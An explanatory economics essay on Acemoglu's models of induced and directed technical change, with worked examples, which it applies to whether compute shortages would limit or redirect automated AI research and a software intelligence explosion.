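The effect can also differ between industries. In a version of the model with many industries, a shortage of labour raises the wage everywhere and every industry employs fewer people. Technology then advances faster in industries where it is strongly labour-saving and more slowly in those where it raises labour's marginal product.

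### A wage rise from 4 to 5

Acemoglu's worked example uses labour L, capital K and land T, with θ as a technology that moves tasks from workers to machines:

G = 3 · (θK^(1/3) + (1 − θ)L^(1/3)) · T^(2/3), with C(θ) = 3θ²/2

He sets capital and land to 1. The marginal gain from raising θ is then 3(1 − L^(1/3)) and the marginal cost is 3θ, so the monopolist chooses θ = 1 − L^(1/3). The wage is (1 − θ)L^(−2/3), which falls as θ rises, so the technology is strongly labour-saving.

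With a labour supply of 1/64, θ is 3/4 and the wage is 4. The government then sets a minimum wage of 5. The middle column below shows what would happen if the technology could not change.

| | Before the minimum wage | Minimum wage, old technology | Minimum wage, new technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Technology, θ | 3/4 | 3/4 | 4/5 |
| Employment | 1/64 | about 1/89 | 1/125 |

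If the technology stayed the same, the higher wage would cut employment by 28 per cent. With fewer workers employed, the monopolist finds it profitable to raise θ to 4/5. This lowers the marginal product of labour, so firms cut more jobs. Employment ends up 49 per cent lower than before the minimum wage.

Total output can still rise, even after subtracting the cost of developing the technology and making the machines. If producers spend half their revenue on the monopolist's machines, this net output rises from 6.47 to 6.60 by Acemoglu's formula. But the result depends on how scarce labour was to begin with. If the labour supply is 1/8, the wage starts at 2, and a minimum wage of 2.5 lowers net output from 6.38 to 6.30, even though θ rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

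Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, give a general condition for a shortage to raise output, using a similar model in which young workers are the scarce input. When the number of young workers changes by one per cent, the percentage change in GDP is:

s_L · (1 − ε_Lθ/ε_θθ)

Here s_L is young workers' share of GDP. The elasticity ε_Lθ is the percentage by which their marginal product falls when θ rises by one per cent, and ε_θθ is the percentage by which the marginal product of θ itself falls. Technology advances in response to a shortage whenever ε_Lθ is positive, but GDP rises only if ε_Lθ is larger than ε_θθ. Suppose young workers receive 40 per cent of GDP. If ε_Lθ is half of ε_θθ, losing one per cent of these workers lowers GDP by 0.2 per cent, half the loss that would occur if technology did not respond. If ε_Lθ is one and a half times ε_θθ, GDP rises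 by 0.2 per cent.

### Why perfect competition rules out induced advances

In these models, the monopolist receives only part of the benefit of improving the technology, so it stops improving it too early. A higher θ therefore raises net output, and a labour shortage that pushes θ up moves it closer to the best level for the economy as a whole.

Acemoglu compares this with an economy in which every producer chooses and pays for its own technology, all markets are competitive and no firm learns from another. He has to assume away large firms' advantage in research, which troubled Nordhaus. Producers receive the full benefit of their technology, and together they choose the θ that maximises net output.

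A labour shortage can still change which technology, θ, firms choose. But if the new technology would have raised net output with the old workforce, firms would already have been using it. At the original amounts of labour and other inputs, a small change in θ has no first-order effect on net output, because a curve is flat at its highest point (the envelope theorem). A larger change would usually have reduced net output, and could not have raised it.

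In the worked example, suppose net output were simply G − C, so that whoever chose θ received the full benefit. With the original workforce of 1/64, moving from θ = 3/4 to θ = 4/5, the technology that suits scarce labour, would lower net output slightly, from 1.594 to 1.590. When the monopolist chooses θ and producers spend half their revenue on machines, the same change with the same workforce would raise net output from 6.47 to 6.69.

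Acemoglu applies this to the old argument that scarce labour made nineteenth-century American industry more advanced than Britain's. In a fully competitive economy, scarcity could have led American firms to use more machinery. But British firms would have installed the same machinery too if it would have raised net output in Britain.

In Hicks's terms, the competitive model allows only induced inventions that would have been unprofitable at the old prices. Hicks thought an increase in capital would still raise labour's total income if it led only to such inventions. He considered the others "really dangerous to the real income of labour", though he expected them to be a small part of all invention.

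Acemoglu shows that induced advances can also occur without market power, in a competitive economy where one firm's technology makes other firms more productive. Each firm ignores the benefit to the others and invests too little in technology, so a shortage that leads all of them to invest more can raise net output.

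## Acemoglu's model of which inputs invention serves

In the workshop example, the inventor considered only one project at a time. Most inventors can also choose which input to invent for, and Acemoglu's models of directed technical change are about that choice.

Acemoglu began with skilled workers. In the 1970s, the share of college graduates in the American workforce grew quickly and their wage advantage shrank, as one would expect when supply rises. In the 1980s the advantage grew again, although graduates were still becoming more plentiful. Acemoglu's *Why Do New Technologies Complement Skills?* (1998) argued that the increase in graduates may have caused both changes. It first lowered graduates' wages, but it also enlarged the market for machines that they use. Inventors then developed more of those machines, which raised the demand for graduates. His *Directed Technical Change* (2002)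 extended the argument to any two inputs.

### Two goods and two kinds of machine

Let H be the number of skilled workers and L the number of unskilled workers, though the same equations apply to land, capital or any other input. Skilled workers make one good and unskilled workers make another. A competitive industry combines the two goods into a final good, and the elasticity of substitution between them is ε (epsilon).

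Skilled and unskilled workers use different machines. A_H is the number of machine designs for skilled workers, and A_L is the number for unskilled workers. More designs make workers more productive, so A_H and A_L serve as the productivity terms in the CES function. The inventor of a design is the only seller of that machine and, as in Romer's models, pays for the research out of the profit.

The demand for a machine depends on how many workers can use it and on the price of what they make. In suitable units, the profit from one design for skilled workers is:

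π_H = β · p_H^(1/β) · H

Here p_H is the price of the skilled workers' good, and β, between 0 and 1, is the workers' share of the revenue from it. Machines take the rest. The same formula holds for unskilled workers, so the relative profit is:

π_H / π_L = (p_H / p_L)^(1/β) · (H / L)

Acemoglu calls the influence of H/L the market-size effect. A design for skilled workers earns more when there are more skilled workers to use it, which attracts invention to the abundant input. He calls the influence of p_H/p_L the price effect. Scarce workers produce little of their good, so the good is expensive and a machine that helps make it is worth more, which attracts invention to the scarce input.

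Hicks considered only the pull of high prices. To find out which effect is stronger, one has to know how far the price of a good falls when more workers make it. If buyers readily switch between the two goods, the price hardly moves. The elasticity of substitution between the workers themselves turns out to be σ = 1 + β(ε − 1), which is above 1 whenever ε is. Substituting for the prices gives, with ∝ meaning "is proportional to":

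π_H / π_L ∝ (A_H / A_L)^(−1/σ) · (H / L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Suppose the number of skilled workers doubles while technology stays the same. The market-size effect doubles the relative profit from inventing for skilled workers. At σ = 0.5, the price effect multiplies this profit by 0.25, so overall it halves and inventors turn to unskilled workers. At σ = 2, the price effect multiplies it by 0.71, so overall it rises by 41 per cent and inventors turn to skilled workers. Inventors therefore favour the scarce input if the two inputs are gross complements and the abundant input if they are gross substitutes.

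### The long run when research uses final output

In the simplest version of the model, research uses up some of the final good, much as a laboratory uses up equipment. One unit of it yields η_H (eta) new designs for skilled workers or η_L for unskilled workers. Inventors work on whichever kind pays better. As designs of that kind accumulate, the good they help to make becomes cheaper and the profit on each design falls. Inventors work on both kinds only when η_H π_H equals η_L π_L, and solving this equation for technology gives:

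A_H / A_L ∝ (H / L)^(σ − 1)

When σ is 0.5, doubling H/L lowers A_H/A_L by 29 per cent in the long run. Both technologies may still improve, but the one that serves the scarcer input improves more.

The relative price of the two inputs depends on their quantities and on technology, through the same formula as in the last section:

w_H / w_L ∝ (A_H / A_L)^((σ − 1)/σ) · (H / L)^(−1/σ)

Putting the long-run technology into this formula leaves a short result:

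w_H / w_L ∝ (H / L)^(σ − 2)

With fixed technology, the exponent on H/L is −1/σ. In the long run it is −(2 − σ), so the economy behaves as if the elasticity of substitution were 1/(2 − σ). This effective elasticity is never lower than σ. It is 0.67 when σ is 0.5, 0.83 when σ is 0.8, and 2 when σ is 1.5. Induced innovation therefore makes it easier to substitute away from a scarce input, as Hicks hoped.

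But when σ is below 1, so is 1/(2 − σ). Inputs that are gross complements in the short run are therefore still gross complements after inventors have responded, and the scarce input's share of costs still rises as it becomes scarcer. Charles Jones's conjecture that complements become easier to substitute in the long run is right in this model, but the elasticity of substitution stays below 1, the value at which the scarce input's cost share would stop rising.

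### State dependence

Research that needs only the final good does not depend on what earlier inventors discovered. In other versions of the model it needs scientists, and their number is fixed, so growth can continue only if past discoveries make them more productive. Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, writes the number of new skilled-worker designs per year as:

η_H · A_H^((1 + δ)/2) · A_L^((1 − δ)/2) · S_H

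S_H is the number of scientists who work on these designs, and δ (delta) is the degree of state dependence. If δ is 0, past designs of either kind help all scientists equally. If δ is 1, scientists benefit only from past designs of the kind they are working on. In between, the more advanced technology is easier to improve, and the productivity of a scientist working on H designs relative to one working on L designs is proportional to (A_H/A_L)^δ.

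Suppose again that σ is below 1 and unskilled workers are scarce. Scientists move to designs for unskilled workers, and each new design makes the next one cheaper to find. They therefore go further in that direction before the two kinds of research become equally profitable. The long-run results become:

A_H / A_L ∝ (H / L)^((σ − 1)/(1 − δσ))

w_H / w_L ∝ (H / L)^((σ − 2 + δ)/(1 − δσ))

These formulas reduce to the ones for research that uses final output when δ = 0. The effective elasticity is now (1 − δσ)/(2 − σ − δ). If σ is below 1, the effective elasticity rises with δ but reaches 1 only at δ = 1.

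The table shows this for a large shortage, in which the ratio of an abundant input to a scarce one rises 100-fold. It assumes that σ is 0.5 and that each input initially accounts for half of total cost.

| Technology | Fall in productivity term of abundant input relative to scarce one | Fall in relative price of abundant input | Scarce input's final cost share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | none | 10,000-fold | 99% |
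| Induced, δ = 0 | 10-fold | 1,000-fold | 91% |
| Induced, δ = 0.5 | 22-fold | 464-fold | 82% |
| Induced, δ = 0.9 | 66-fold | 152-fold | 60% |
| Induced, δ approaches 1 | 100-fold | 100-fold | 50% |

At δ = 0, induced innovation removes nine-tenths of the change in the price ratio, but the scarce input still accounts for 91 per cent of costs. Invention offsets the shortage completely only as δ approaches 1. The scarce input's productivity per unit then rises a hundredfold relative to the abundant input's, which restores the original ratio of effective inputs.

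When δ is 1, cost shares return to their old level after any change in supply, as they did in Kennedy's theory. In a 2003 paper, Acemoglu used this case to show how profit-seeking inventors could end up augmenting only labour while capital accumulates. But the result requires δ to be exactly 1. If δ and σ are both below 1, the scarcer input's share keeps rising as long as its relative supply keeps falling.

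To estimate δ, Acemoglu compares countries or firms with different stocks of patents in two competing technologies. If past patents in one technology give no special help to further work on it, a country or firm with a large lead should see that lead shrink in percentage terms, other things equal. The more slowly leads shrink, the closer δ is to 1. He applies the method to automation patents, car patents and medical research.

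### How long the adjustment takes

These formulas compare one long-run state with another. When σ is below 1, the economy reaches the new state because an advance in one technology makes the good made with it cheaper, which discourages further work on that technology. In Acemoglu's model, all scientists work on the technology that has fallen behind until it catches up.

Even so, catching up can take a long time. Suppose two lines of research are equally productive, σ is 0.5, δ is 0, and technology was growing by 2 per cent a year before the shortage. If the supply ratio doubles, Acemoglu's equations imply that catching up takes about nine years. If the ratio rises 100-fold, it takes about 108 years, and technology for the abundant input makes no progress in the meantime. More scientists would shorten both times.

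When σ is above 1, the economy may never settle into a balance between the two technologies. If δσ exceeds 1, the leading technology becomes so much easier to improve that research keeps favoring it despite the falling price of its good. From almost any starting point, one technology eventually gets all the research and the other stops advancing. A small early lead can then matter more than which input is scarce.

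### Weak and strong bias

The formulas for relative technology change direction at σ = 1, and so does the link between augmenting an input and favouring it. The two reversals cancel out. If σ is above 1, inventors augment the abundant input, and doing so favours it. If σ is below 1, they augment the scarce input, which favours the abundant one. The change in technology multiplies the abundant input's relative price by:

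(H / L)^((σ − 1)² / (σ(1 − δσ)))

As long as δσ is below 1, this exponent cannot be negative, because it contains a square. So when an input becomes more abundant, the technology this induces favours that input, or neither input if σ = 1, a result called weak equilibrium bias.

In *Equilibrium Bias of Technology* (2005; final version 2007), Acemoglu compared this result with Hicks's sentence about inventions that economise on an expensive input. If "economise" means augmenting the scarce input relative to the other, Hicks was right whenever σ is below 1. If it means shifting relative demand away from the expensive input and towards the plentiful one, the result supports him at any σ other than 1. But many economists read him as predicting that technology becomes less biased towards an input as that input becomes more abundant, which is never true in this model.

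Weak bias only reduces the fall in the abundant input's relative price. Under strong equilibrium bias, the induced technology favours the abundant input so much that its relative price rises. By the formula above, this happens when σ is greater than 2 − δ. Suppose σ is 1.6 and the number of skilled workers doubles. With fixed technology, their relative wage falls by 35 per cent. With induced technology and no state dependence, it falls by 24 per cent. If δ is 0.5, the relative wage eventually rises by 41 per cent.

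An economist who plotted wages against numbers of workers over several decades would then see an upward-sloping demand curve. Each firm still hires fewer skilled workers when they cost more, but the curve slopes upwards because inventors respond to the whole market. Strong bias cannot occur between gross complements, because δ is no higher than 1 and strong bias therefore requires σ above 1. Walker Hanlon later looked for strong bias in British cotton spinning during the American Civil War.

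### How general the results are

The 2002 model assumes a CES function and inventions that each augment one input or the other. In the 2007 paper, Acemoglu examined how much the results depend on these assumptions. If inventions still augment inputs, the results hold for less restrictive production and research-cost functions, with σ and δ evaluated at the economy's current position. The 2007 paper reverses the sign of δ, defining it as how quickly improvements become more expensive, so its condition for strong bias is σ > 2 + δ.

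When technology is not input-augmenting, weak bias in relative prices can fail. In one of Acemoglu's counterexamples, output before research costs is Hθ + Lθ², where θ is the level of technology, and research costs C₀θ²/2. If C₀ is 4 and L is 1, the best θ is H/2, so raising H from 2 to 4 raises θ from 1 to 2. The marginal product of H, which is θ, doubles, but the marginal product of L, which is θ², quadruples, so the increase in H has led to an invention that halves the price of H relative to L.

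H still gained in absolute terms, and Acemoglu proved that this part of the result is very general. As in the last section, one cross-derivative, here F_Hθ, governs both how technology responds to H and how technology changes H's marginal product. With F as output minus the cost of research, multiplying the two responses gives:

(F_Hθ)² / (−F_θθ)

The denominator is again positive, so the induced change in technology cannot lower H's marginal product. The proof does not assume a CES function, and it holds whether competing firms, a monopolist or a government laboratory chooses the technology.

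It applies to small changes, however. Acemoglu gives an example of a large change, in which increasing an input from 1 to 5 encourages a technology that raises the input's marginal product when there is less than 4 of it but lowers it at 5. Ruling this out requires assuming that better technology raises the input's marginal product over the whole range. The result for a hundredfold change in supply, as in the table above, therefore depends much more on the assumed production function than the result for a change of a few per cent does.

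Strong bias has a stricter condition. In its absolute form, strong bias means that an input's price rises when the input becomes more abundant. Acemoglu showed that, for small changes, this happens only if F is not jointly concave in the input and technology. Joint concavity means that F curves downwards in every direction, including those in which H and θ change together. Without it, the economy can be at a saddle point of F, where firms are using the best amount of H for the current technology and the inventor has developed the best technology for the current H, but increasing both would raise F.

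In Acemoglu's example, F = 4√H + Hθ − θ²/2, and the inventor always chooses the technology θ = H. When H is 1, the marginal product of H is 3. If H rises to 4 but θ stays at 1, the marginal product falls to 2. Once θ also rises to 4, the marginal product is 5.

The fully competitive economy of the last section has no such saddle points if firms can vary their technology smoothly, so strong bias is impossible there. Strong bias becomes possible when inventors and users are separate and many firms can use one design. It can also occur if firms must jump between distinct technologies.

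### Automation, expensive resources and unequal mark-ups

The counterexamples left open whether weak bias holds for automation, because a machine that takes over a worker's task does not simply augment labour or capital. Löbbing (2020), in *Essays on Economic Inequality*, proved that weak bias in relative prices can hold without input-augmenting technology. The main requirement is that increasing all inputs in the same proportion does not tilt technology towards one of them. Acemoglu's counterexample does not meet this requirement. If H rises from 2 to 3 and L from 1 to 1.5, the best θ rises from 1 to 3, which favours L even though neither input has become scarcer.

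Löbbing applied the theorem to a model in which machines take over the simpler tasks. When skilled workers become more plentiful relative to unskilled ones, firms automate more of the unskilled workers' tasks. If the productivity of machines is fixed, unskilled workers still gain overall from being scarcer. If inventors can improve the machines, more automation makes better machines worth developing, and better machines lead to more automation. When inventors respond strongly, unskilled wages can fall even though unskilled workers have become scarcer, which is the opposite of the relief people usually expect from induced innovation.

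Acemoglu's 2023 paper adds resources such as fuel to the two-good model. Petrol and electric cars, for example, are fairly close substitutes. If σ is above 1, a higher petrol price shrinks the market for petrol cars and inventors switch to electric ones, which saves petrol by replacing the engines that burn it. If σ is below 1, people cannot easily do without the good that needs the expensive resource, so that good's price rises a lot and inventors work harder on the technology that makes it. To interpret evidence that inventors responded to an expensive fuel, we therefore need to know which technology they improved.

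The paper also covers whether the direction inventors choose is good for society. Inventors seek profit, so they work too much on technologies that sell at high mark-ups and on those that harm third parties, for instance through pollution. Suppose sellers charge 40 per cent above cost for one kind of machine and 20 per cent above cost for another, and neither harms anyone. By Acemoglu's formula, with σ at 0.5 and no state dependence, the ratio of high-mark-up to low-mark-up technology ends up about 1.3 times what would be best for society. With σ at 1.5 and δ at 0.5, it ends up about 25 times the best ratio, because inventors then respond far more strongly to differences in profit.

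Acemoglu also notes that researchers may choose a subject because it is exciting or good for their reputation, rather than for profit, and that a whole industry may wrongly believe that only one approach can work. He suggests treating such beliefs as errors about η_H and η_L, the productivity of each line of research. Inventors who underestimate how much they could discover about a scarce input will do too little work on it, even when its price gives them a strong incentive.

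## What the models predict for automated AI research

An AI lab can run short of computing power because it gains researchers or because it loses chips. Both changes leave less compute for each researcher, but they have different effects on how much a compute-saving method is worth.

### More researchers or fewer chips

Suppose research effort is a CES function of research compute and cognitive labour, with constant returns, and that compute accounts for 70 per cent of cost and cognitive labour for 30 per cent, close to Ho and Whitfill's central guess. A method that makes compute one per cent more productive then raises research effort by 0.7 per cent. This gain depends on the marginal product of compute and on how much compute the lab has.

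More researchers raise the marginal product of compute and leave the amount of compute alone, so the payoff rises whatever the value of σ. Losing chips also raises the marginal product of compute, but the method then has fewer chips to improve. With s_L for cognitive labour's cost share, the formulas for marginal products give:

percentage change in payoff from one per cent more cognitive labour = s_L/σ

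percentage change in payoff from one per cent less compute = s_L/σ − 1

A small cut in compute therefore raises the payoff only if σ is below cognitive labour's cost share, which is 0.3 here. A one per cent cut raises the payoff by 0.5 per cent if σ is 0.2, but lowers it by 0.4 per cent if σ is 0.5.

The table shows the gain from a one per cent improvement in the productivity of compute or of cognitive labour, as a percentage of the lab's original research effort. Before either change, the gains are 0.70 for compute and 0.30 for labour in every row.

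| σ | Ten times the researchers: compute | Ten times the researchers: labour | Ten per cent less compute: compute | Ten per cent less compute: labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.09 | under 0.001 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 0.056 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.56 | 0.64 | 0.29 |

Even at σ = 0.2, only a modest cut in compute raises the payoff. As compute shrinks, its share of cost grows and labour's share falls towards σ. The payoff peaks when the lab has lost about 13 per cent of its compute and returns to its original level after a loss of about 25 per cent.

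The effect of losing compute also depends on whether the loss comes before or after an increase in researchers. At σ = 0.5, a tenfold increase in researchers cuts labour's cost share from 30 to 4 per cent. If the lab then loses one per cent of its compute, the payoff falls by 0.92 per cent, because research effort has become almost proportional to compute.

These payoffs show whether a lab that can expand its search for new methods should look harder for compute-saving ones. A lab with a fixed amount of search effort will instead compare the payoffs for compute and labour. When cognitive labour rises by one per cent relative to compute, for either reason, the ratio of the compute payoff to the labour payoff changes by (1 − σ)/σ per cent. Invention therefore shifts towards augmenting compute if σ is below 1, shifts towards augmenting labour if σ is above 1, and keeps the same direction if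 σ equals 1. In the table, having ten times as many researchers raises the ratio from 2.3 to 23 at σ = 0.5 and lowers it to 0.74 at σ = 2.

At σ = 0.5, a chip shortage would thus make compute-saving methods less valuable, but the lab would still put a larger share of its effort into them. As in Acemoglu's model, this shift would only partly offset the shortage as long as σ and state dependence, δ, are both below 1.

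The right cost share for these calculations will be hard to find. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) predicts that compute's share of research spending will rise as AI systems take over work from people. But chips that run AI researchers supply cognitive labour in this model, so a lab's total spending on chips will be a poor guide to the share of experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on what labs spend running AI systems for research.

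### Three ways to save compute

Some methods let a lab train a model to a given performance with less compute. The lab can then run more experiments on models of a fixed ability, but not more experiments near the size of its biggest training runs. Whitfill and Wu measure the number of these large experiments by the ratio of research compute to training compute, which better algorithms don't change.

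A lab can also learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments, for instance by choosing them better or stopping the hopeless ones early. Whitfill and Wu include a factor, x, for how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and they hold it constant. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-sized one, x is 1,000 and the lab can run a thousand times as many. If automated researchers could keep raising x, they would relieve the shortage even in the case where reducing the compute needed for training does not.

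Methods that let finished models run on less compute have a different effect, because they let the same chips run more automated researchers, which are themselves finished models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double running efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two researchers. Progress speeds up if the next doubling takes three papers, which the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and slows down if it takes six, which they finish in three months.

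Tadepalli compares gains in how efficiently AI systems run to population growth among AI researchers. He estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes the systems about 2.1 times as efficient. For progress to accelerate on a fixed supply of chips, each doubling must make them at least twice as efficient, and his margin of error includes values well below that.

Reducing the chips needed to run each AI researcher therefore multiplies the input that is already abundant. If the chips for experiments are a separate, fixed stock, this worsens the imbalance. A lab that can move chips between the two uses may do better. Suppose it does best by splitting its chips equally between running researchers and experiments, and each researcher comes to need half as many chips. By the CES formula, the best share for experiments rises to 59 per cent if σ is 0.5, so the saving frees some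 chips for experiments. If σ is 2, the best share for experiments falls to 33 per cent.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that if experiments are the bottleneck, a lab should save its chips for experiments and run no automated researchers until their ideas are better than those of the best people. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months, though presumably from a very low level.

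Progress in each of the three kinds of method can also speed up progress in the others. Cunningham and colleagues model training efficiency and running efficiency as separate stocks. Better training produces more capable models, which find ways to run models with less compute. The lab can then run more AI researchers to work on training. This loop can sustain an acceleration that better training alone could not, but only while extra researchers still help to improve training.

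### A lab that sells no machines

The inventors in Acemoglu's model sell machines, but an AI lab mostly invents methods for its own use. For the lab, the closest equivalent to market size is the amount of its own compute that a method can make more productive, so losing chips can discourage research into saving compute.

A lab that keeps a method secret receives most of the benefit. This makes it closer to Acemoglu's competitive economy, where firms already use every technology that would raise their net output. A shortage could change such a lab's methods, but it could not push the lab into a worthwhile advance that it had neglected. If methods spread to other labs, each lab ignores the benefit to the others and invests too little, so a shortage could lead it to make such an advance.

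Another difference is that the search for compute-saving methods itself uses compute, so scarcity can discourage it. Suppose a method takes 1,000 chip-days of testing to find and cuts the compute needed for later experiments by 10 per cent. A lab that plans 20,000 chip-days of later experiments would save 2,000, so the search is worthwhile. A lab that can run only 8,000 would save 800, less than the search uses. The price of a chip-day makes no difference, since the search and the saving are both measured in chip-days.

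If finding the same method took only thinking, cheap cognitive labour could make the search worthwhile for both labs. An abundance of researchers should therefore favour the discovery of compute-saving methods that need a lot of thought and little testing. It is uncertain how far extra thought can replace tests. In *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems choose experiments, a version of Claude that thought much longer used experimental compute an estimated 1.38 times as efficiently, but the margin of error included no gain.

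Acemoglu's long-run formulas also assume that inventors can keep improving either input. Tadepalli points out that labs can make some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data, only once. Other gains are limited in size. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, code that uses chips at 50 per cent efficiency can become at most twice as fast. In another of their examples, a process has two necessary steps that start out using equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that step's compute use to a tenth makes the whole process 1.8 times as efficient, and further progress on the step can never make the process more than twice as efficient as it was at the start.

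Cognitive labour may also be less abundant than the number of AI researchers suggests. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that a large research effort needs ways to divide and coordinate the work, which may not develop fast enough if the number of researchers grows very quickly. A million AI copies that mostly duplicate each other's work would add little effective labour, so they would create a smaller shortage of compute than a million copies doing different work.

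### The case for a compute bottleneck

Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1 and research compute is fixed, algorithms could improve explosively only if each advance made further proportional gains easier to find. They think this is implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause explosive improvement without AI.

If σ is exactly 1, research effort has no ceiling, but progress still may not accelerate. In the usual growth model, it accelerates if each doubling of research effort more than doubles software efficiency. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research meet this condition if research needs only AI researchers. But if compute accounts for two-thirds of research and stays fixed, a given percentage increase in researchers raises research effort by only a third as much, and none of the estimates meet the condition.

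Sceptics can also argue that past algorithmic progress depended on growing compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as the result of experiments. In this model, if compute grows half as fast, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete also grows half as fast. If researchers also contribute and their numbers keep growing as before, the growth of task length still falls by about 45 per cent. These results follow from the model's assumptions, but they show that much of the recorded software progress could have resulted from buying more chips.

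The methods that labs have already found may also need large training runs to work. In the usual model, an AI system's capability, C, is algorithmic efficiency, A, multiplied by training compute, T. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) · T

If T is fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising A further doesn't increase it. Automated researchers could then discover excellent algorithms that the lab has too few chips to use.

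### The case against a compute bottleneck

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest why existing methods might suit large training runs. Labs were buying more compute every year, so they had little incentive to find algorithms that make the best use of small runs. A lab facing a long compute shortage, or an AI system asked to improve itself on fixed chips, might develop such algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this "directed technical change", and it is the closest this debate comes to Hicks's original argument.

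Forethought expects better algorithms to let the same chips run both more experiments and more AI researchers. If so, and if σ is below 1, the slower-growing of these two inputs limits the growth of research effort. An explosion is still possible if both improve fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Gross complementarity is a serious obstacle only if progress on one input stalls, and induced innovation would direct more effort to that input.

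Sceptics reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs matter. Forethought answers that the world could run far fewer of these at the end of the past decade than at the start, because the largest runs grew much faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is strong evidence that progress is not proportional to the number of such experiments. But labs also hired many more researchers over the same period, which may have hidden a smaller effect of running fewer experiments.

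Forethought also doubts that estimates of σ from other industries apply to AI research. They usually come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of having more workers but not better ones. The median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if all of a lab's researchers were as good as its best.

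Forethought's own range for σ is about 0.83 to 1, which it infers from the limits on progress that different values imply. A σ of 0.77 would cap progress at ten times its present pace even with unlimited superhuman researchers. Forethought finds that implausible because such researchers could do so much to shrink experiments, stop them early and speed up code. It also argues that there are several routes to better AI and that labs would choose the one that needed the least compute. These are judgements, informed by conversations with AI researchers, and a sceptic could accept the tenfold cap instead.

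Forethought concludes that compute is unlikely to stop an acceleration in its early stages. It considers the difference between σ = 0.83 and σ = 1 small until cognitive labour has grown about 100,000-fold. With equal weights, however, a thousandfold increase in labour already makes research 32 times as fast at σ = 1 but only 10 times as fast at σ = 0.83. Forethought gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 within a year.

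In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) judge the evidence on compute to be mixed. They think the main uncertainty is whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at a much larger scale, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones and may get better at it.

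The supply of chips need not stay fixed for long, either. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a loop in which higher output pays for more research. In its simulation, fully automated software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to explosive growth within six years. A lab that expects to resolve a shortage by buying more chips has less reason to invent ways to use fewer.

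### Estimates of σ from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu made the only direct estimates of σ between research compute and cognitive labour that the later papers cite. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, Google's DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a lab minimises its costs, it should use more compute per worker as wages rise relative to the price of compute, and the strength of this response is σ:

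ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/r)

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute.

Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over the period, and the labs increased their compute per worker by an even larger percentage. The baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which makes compute and staff gross substitutes.

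The other version replaces compute with the number of experiments that a lab could run at the size of its largest models. Those models grew faster than the price of compute fell, so each such experiment became more expensive relative to staff. The labs spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if experiments and staff were complements. The estimate of σ is −0.10 (standard error 0.18). σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

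If the baseline were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer. But the version with large experiments relies on weaker data. Whitfill and Wu took one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company and year. Their data therefore contain no variation in the number of large experiments a lab could run. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that OpenAI's experiments used nine times as much compute as its final training runs in 2024. If the true ratio changed over time, assuming a constant one could badly distort the result, although an error of the same factor every year would not.

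The baseline has its own problem, which is that it leaves out the productivity of compute, A_K. When algorithms double in efficiency, each chip does twice as much useful work, and the price of that work halves even if chips cost the same. Including this changes the equation to:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/r) + (σ − 1) · ln(A_K)

Algorithms improved during the same years that compute became cheaper, so without the last term, the regression attributes the effects of both to the price of compute. Lau and Yotopoulos warned about this confusion between substitution and invention. If σ is above 1, better algorithms lead labs to buy more chips per worker, and the regression overstates how strongly labs respond to prices.

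Whitfill and Wu accepted this criticism in an online discussion of their work. They reran the baseline, assuming that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, and got a σ of 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. That would make compute and labour mild complements rather than gross substitutes. But their equation adjusted only the price of compute for better algorithms, and the CES model requires the same adjustment to its quantity. The full correction adds the same amount to the growth rates of compute per worker and the relative price of labour, so compute per worker still grows faster. As long as steady trends drive the result, the correction therefore moves σ towards 1 but not below it. A rough calculation from the two estimates, 2.58 and 0.89, puts the corrected σ at about 1.5.

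The correction does not change the version with large experiments, because A_K raises effective research compute and effective training compute equally and cancels out. The two versions therefore still put σ on opposite sides of 1, which implies opposite directions for invention.

Later papers have not settled the matter. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, but takes these values from an existing model of AI automation. The values also describe substitution between research tasks, some done by AI systems and some by people, and so leave out the compute needed for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence on labour and experimental compute inconclusive. They propose giving teams random amounts of each or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

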